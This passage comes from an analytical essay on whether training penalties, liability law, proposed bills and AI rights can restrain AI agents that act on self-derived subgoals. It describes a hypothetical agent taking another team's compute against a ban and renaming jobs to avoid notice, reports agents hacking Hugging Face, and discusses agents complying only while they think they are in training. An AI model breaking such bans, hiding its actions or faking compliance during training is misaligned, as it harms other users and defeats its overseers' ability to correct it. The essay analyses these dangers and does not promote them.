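The MONA paper, from January 2025, didn't recommend its method for the AI systems of the time, because they could do only limited harm. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face through a long chain of steps, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the agents' habit of probing outside systems. MONA is meant to remove incentives of this kind. But two of the paper's three experiments used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks, and the other used no language model, so they can't show how well the method would work on such agents.

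MONA would not stop the simulation agent from seeking 60 more hours. If the overseer approved of filling in the form, training would encourage the agent to do so. But it would no longer encourage preparations whose purpose the overseer couldn't see, such as renaming jobs on Monday so that nobody would notice them on Thursday.

### Whether a training penalty is a sanction

Some researchers define sanctions broadly enough to include every penalty term for breaking a rule. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) defines a sanction as a positive or negative reaction to behaviour that gives a learner feedback in the form of a reward. In the study, agents gather berries and can throw them to one another. Each agent's own software adds 0.4 to its reward when the agent improves the position of the worst-off agent, and subtracts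 0.4 when the agent could have done so but didn't. Woodgate and colleagues compare the subtraction to guilt.

If a sanction is instead a disadvantage imposed on someone for breaking a rule, a training penalty meets only part of the definition. Developers who subtract 100 from the agent's reward whenever it charges another team are responding to a broken ban. But it isn't clear that the agent is any worse off, since the number only adjusts the model's internal settings. That adjustment doesn't require the model to want reward, know about the number or understand that it broke a rule.

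A sanction gives an existing agent a reason to choose another means to its goal, whereas training changes the agent's dispositions, so the agent that acts afterwards differs from the one that broke the ban. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. The comparison fits training rather than sanctions, because an antibiotic changes a population of bacteria without giving any of them a reason to behave differently.

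Cancelling a penalty should show whether an agent was complying because of the threat or because of its training. If only the threat kept it from using another team's account, it can use the account as soon as it learns that the threat is gone. If training removed the inclination, it will probably keep leaving the account alone until somebody retrains it, even if it reads that the penalty was cancelled.

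Punishment can change people's dispositions too, but it also gives them a reason to stop. A child who gets into trouble for taking other children's toys may at first stop to avoid more trouble and later lose interest in taking them. A training penalty can change a system that never had such a reason.

The distinction becomes less clear if a system knows that it is in training. Bostrom expects many agents to want to keep their final goals unchanged, and a training penalty could change them. Such an agent would have a reason to obey the ban for as long as it thought it was being trained. The penalty would then be a sanction, with an unwanted change to the agent's goals as the punishment. It would also have the usual weakness of a sanction. Training would have had no bad behaviour to correct, so the agent could go back to charging other teams once it believed that training was over.

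Shams and colleagues' planner weighs the cost assigned to a violation as a person might weigh a fine. But if nobody takes anything from the program after a violation, the cost only reflects how strongly the designers want the program to avoid it. The cost is then part of the program's preferences rather than a prediction of a penalty.

The practical difference for a self-derived subgoal is that training can also change the subgoal itself. Developers could, for example, reward the agent for reporting shortages and penalise every attempt to get more resources. The group might not want that, since the agent would then not apply for more hours. If the group wants an agent that applies for hours but doesn't take them from other teams, developers have to train it to distinguish between these two means without changing the subgoal.

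## Whom the law can punish when an AI agent acts on its own subgoal

Suppose the simulation agent's training fails and it charges 60 hours to another team. That team runs short on Thursday, misses a deadline and wants compensation. It can't sue the agent, because an AI system is not a legal person. Only legal persons, meaning human beings and bodies such as companies, can owe damages or stand trial. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that nobody can fine or jail an AI agent, so courts will look for a person or company behind it. Here that could be the company that trained the model, the vendor that sold it as an agent, or the research group that set it to work.

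### An act that nobody intended

Many offences require intent or knowledge. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. When an agent acts on a self-derived subgoal, the elements of this offence are split between two parties. The agent picked the forbidden account, and its written plan may mention the ban. The group is a party a court could convict, but it didn't know about the job until an administrator found it.

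Charging a job to another team might not be hacking even if a person did it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. The cluster accepts such jobs from anyone, so a defendant could argue that the ban on them only limited how people may use the cluster. The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer case of hacking.

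Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on that attack, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. But in the real case, no employee carried out the attack. The difference matters because an employee can commit a crime, and American law often holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in their work. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the Act as it now stands.

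Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the company behind the first such incident could say it hadn't known its agents might do this. He seems right about the general risk, but knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that a particular agent will. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows. If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule, a company can expect a single run to go well, but it can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that at least one of 1,000 runs will break a rule. It still can't tell which run that will be or who will suffer.

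A court might still decide that this isn't knowledge of any particular offence. Recklessness, consciously taking an unjustified risk, describes the company's position better, and some criminal statutes require only recklessness. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a congressional event in October made this point, but also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

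### Carelessness, defects and dangerous activities

A civil claim for negligence doesn't require intent. As Keith explains, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises.

American judges sometimes test whether a precaution was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

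B < P × L

Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance that the agent would charge another team, and that this would cost that team $20,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so if the group could have added a check on every job's account for $200, it was careless not to. Negligence normally requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the group never expected the agent to form such a subgoal. The group had clearly thought of this kind of harm, because it had written a ban on using other teams' allocations.

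The other team's bigger problem may be that it lost only time and money. American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. The team's case would be easier if the agent's jobs had damaged its equipment.

The group could also blame the agent for the loss. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted in 2025, rules out one version of this argument. People who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend themselves by asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The state Assembly approved the final version of the bill 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and the section took effect on 1 January 2026.

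It doesn't make anyone liable, however. A claimant still has to prove something else, such as a lack of ordinary care, for which people were already responsible according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The section also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, about the fault of others. So the group couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could argue that no careful user would have expected this, or that the administrators should have made the cluster reject such jobs.

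When an agent acts on a self-derived subgoal, the fact that nobody suggested the act supports both the forbidden argument, that the agent acted on its own, and the permitted one, that nobody foresaw the act. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It also doesn't remove the need to prove a defendant's state of mind where a claim requires it. Dickinson Wright describes a suit against OpenAI by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, under California's computer-crime law among others. Such laws generally require knowing or intentional conduct, so the group would still have to address what OpenAI knew.

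Product liability concerns what people made rather than what they did. The other team could claim that the agent's design was defective because a safer one was available, such as one that checks the account before submitting a job. Or it could claim that the developer knew its agents lose track of prohibitions during long tasks and failed to warn users. Neither claim depends on whether anyone intended the subgoal.

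It is less clear whether an AI system is legally a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products, according to Sen. Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The bill has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers.

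Some activities make people liable for the harm they cause, however careful they are. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and carry a serious risk of physical harm even when people take care. Running simulations on a shared cluster doesn't qualify. Training thousands of agents to break into software is more likely to qualify, but damage to data may not count as physical harm.

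Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. One argument for it comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who showed in 1980 that negligence rules give people a reason to take care but no reason to do a risky activity less often once they are careful enough. Under strict liability, a company also pays for accidents that happen despite its care, so it has a reason to run fewer risky tests.

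Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has compared AI agents with dogs and their owners. The comparison suits self-derived subgoals because a dog also acts for purposes its owner didn't choose, and this doesn't excuse the owner. Under traditional common law, owners are strictly liable if they knew or had reason to know that their dog was unusually dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone before. Many American states make owners liable even for the first bite.

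Kajunju's argument about repeat incidents resembles the traditional rule for dog bites, but one dog's bite is weak evidence about another dog. Two copies of the same model are much more alike than two dogs, so a violation by one is good evidence about the other. It is weaker evidence about next year's model, which the developer may have trained differently.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would directly address the problem of intent. (Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes, is a different bill.) MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarizes the main provisions of the Hawley-Murphy bill. Despite its headline, the bill would make people and companies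 liable, not AI agents.

Parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to operators who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

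Neither test requires anyone to have wanted the hack, so a developer would not be excused because its agent came up with the idea itself. Several leading developers have disclosed that their agents hacked somebody, so they could hardly deny knowing that their agents could do this. Cases against them would probably depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, much as a negligence claim would. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley pushed for strict developer liability at a hearing the day before, but the provisions that MeriTalk describes would give a developer with reasonable safeguards a defence.

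The test for operators is harder to interpret because, in MeriTalk's description, the agent itself "recklessly causes" the damage. Taken literally, this would require a court to decide whether an AI agent had consciously ignored a risk. In an earlier newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court could apply that version without assessing the agent's state of mind.

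The simulation example would probably fall outside the bill, because the bill concerns hacking and the agent used an option that the cluster left open.

Accounts of the bill's progress differ slightly. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, while Hawley said in a press release carried by Targeted News Service that they had announced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the new Congress meets in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so as of December the sponsors have only a few weeks left before they would have to start again.

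### Punishing the machine

English law once acted against the object that did the harm. If a cart or a horse killed somebody, the Crown could take it as a deodand. In practice, a jury usually valued the object and the owner paid that sum. Nobody had to show that the owner was at fault. When juries began to put large deodands on railway engines, companies objected, and Parliament abolished the practice in 1846. In the same year, it gave the families of people killed by a wrongful act a right to compensation.

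A deodand on the simulation agent would mean deleting or confiscating it. This would cost its owner money, but the other team would get nothing, and confiscating a program achieves little when it is easy to copy.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether criminal law could do better by convicting the AI itself when it does something that would be a crime for a person and no human behind it is criminally at fault. A hack that an AI agent derived as its own subgoal might be such a case. The usual objection is that a machine can't have a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law already convicts companies by attributing their employees' states of mind to them, and that some offences require no guilty mind. They think a coherent case for punishing AI is possible, but they reject punishing it because that would require radical legal changes and might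 have serious drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

Whether punishing an AI would make sense also depends on what punishment is for. Punishment could deter an agent that has something to lose and considers the threat when it plans. Today's agents may not reliably meet these conditions. Abbott and Sarch point to a broader deterrent effect on the people who develop and use AI systems, who would not want to lose them. That could work, but fining those people would have the same effect without a trial of the software.

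Incapacitation, which means stopping an offender from doing more harm, applies most easily because it requires no guilt, understanding or fear. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. A draft bill by the AI company Anthropic would let the US Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could ask only if there was a foreseeable danger that the model would soon cause losses above $1 billion or leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt. An agent that takes 60 hours falls far below that threshold, but the group can switch it off without asking a judge. Stopping an agent works only if somebody controls every copy, and nobody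 does once a developer has published the model for anyone to download.

Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, and an AI agent that norms can't govern has done nothing to deserve punishment. Even if an agent can knowingly break a rule, deleting it or reducing its reward probably doesn't make it suffer. Someone who thinks that AI systems can have experiences would have to take retribution more seriously, and would also have more reason to worry about punishing the wrong system.

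Condemnation is different because its audience includes the victims and the public. By convicting an AI, a court could declare that what happened to the victim was wrong, even if the AI understood nothing. Abbott and Sarch count this as a possible benefit. But a court can also condemn the act in a judgment against a company, and convicting the software might leave people thinking the company had done nothing wrong.

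### Duties and rights for AI agents

An AI agent could have legal duties without facing punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. It also proposes that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws even when their principals tell them to. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws and reason about how they apply.

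Such an agent would pursue its subgoals only by lawful means. It might still aim to get 60 more hours, but it would drop any plan that involved fraud or hacking. The group's ban is not a law, so the agent would also need to treat ordinary instructions from its principals as binding. The proposal also works only if developers can train agents to obey reliably, since the duty alone gives an agent no motive to comply.

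The agent's duty could still help courts hold the people behind it liable. Under respondeat superior, employers are liable for torts, or civil wrongs, that their employees commit in their work, and some scholars want to extend this rule to the people behind AI agents (their principals). LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort. An agent with no duties can't commit one, so its principal wouldn't be liable under the rule. Courts could treat the agent's act as if a human had done it, but LawAI argues that this would encourage them to overlook important differences between people and AI systems. A legislature could avoid both problems by making principals liable for specified harms.

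Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider what would happen if training failed and future AI systems had goals that people don't share. They argue that without any rights, such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma with humanity. Each side would do best by disabling the other, whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace. They argue that a right not to be harmed would change little, and instead propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Each side could then gain from many small trades, and would lose those gains by attacking.

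The same idea could give the simulation agent something to lose. Suppose it can earn 20 a week for as long as people trust it, and values each week's income at 95 per cent of the previous week's. Its future income is worth 20 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 380. If the chance of detection is 0.2, breaking the ban would cost it 76 on average, more than the 60 it would gain. An agent with its own money could also buy the 60 hours from a commercial provider, so it would have less reason to take them.

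However, future income would not motivate an agent that cares only about meeting a deadline this Friday. Trade also would not restrain an agent that could easily take what it wanted. If the convergence thesis is right, property rights would also help agents whose goals people dislike to accumulate resources lawfully. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about future systems that can make their own long-term plans, and it gives little reason to grant property rights to an agent that runs simulations.

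### How a fine on a company reaches the agent

A company also derives subgoals from its goals. If it wants to make a profit and its agents' violations cost it money, preventing them becomes one of its subgoals. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to look for risks, test for them and build in protections before release. Hawley similarly predicted at the September hearing that liable companies would pay more attention to how they develop and train their models.

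Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month on shared clusters and charge the wrong team in 0.5 per cent of them. Each of these 50 violations costs $4,000, and the developer has to pay for the half that are discovered. It can expect to pay $100,000 a month, so it would gain from any change that prevented the violations for less. It could increase the penalty for using other teams' accounts in training, have the software check each account, or train its agents to report a shortage early. The sanction on the company would then reach the agent as a penalty term or a blocked action, whether or not the agent has any information about the law.

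A court order can be more specific than a fine. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

But the company responds to its own expected costs, which may differ from the harm its agents do. If it pays for only half of the violations, it has only half the incentive to prevent them. It might save money by training agents whose violations are harder to trace. Liability can also discourage a company from investigating. Ohm could compare OpenAI's incident to a confessed crime because there were detailed reports of it, and another company might conclude that it is safer to keep fewer records. The Hawley and Murphy bill would partly counter this by including the words "had reason to know", since a developer couldn't escape liability by not testing. At the same hearing,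 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, recommended preserving agents' written reasoning.

Contracts can also move the cost to somebody with less control over the agent. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the research group had signed such terms, it might have to bear the other team's loss. It could limit what the agent can do on the cluster or ask for 160 hours at the start, but it couldn't retrain the model. The developer would have a reason to retrain it only if enough customers threatened to switch to another model.
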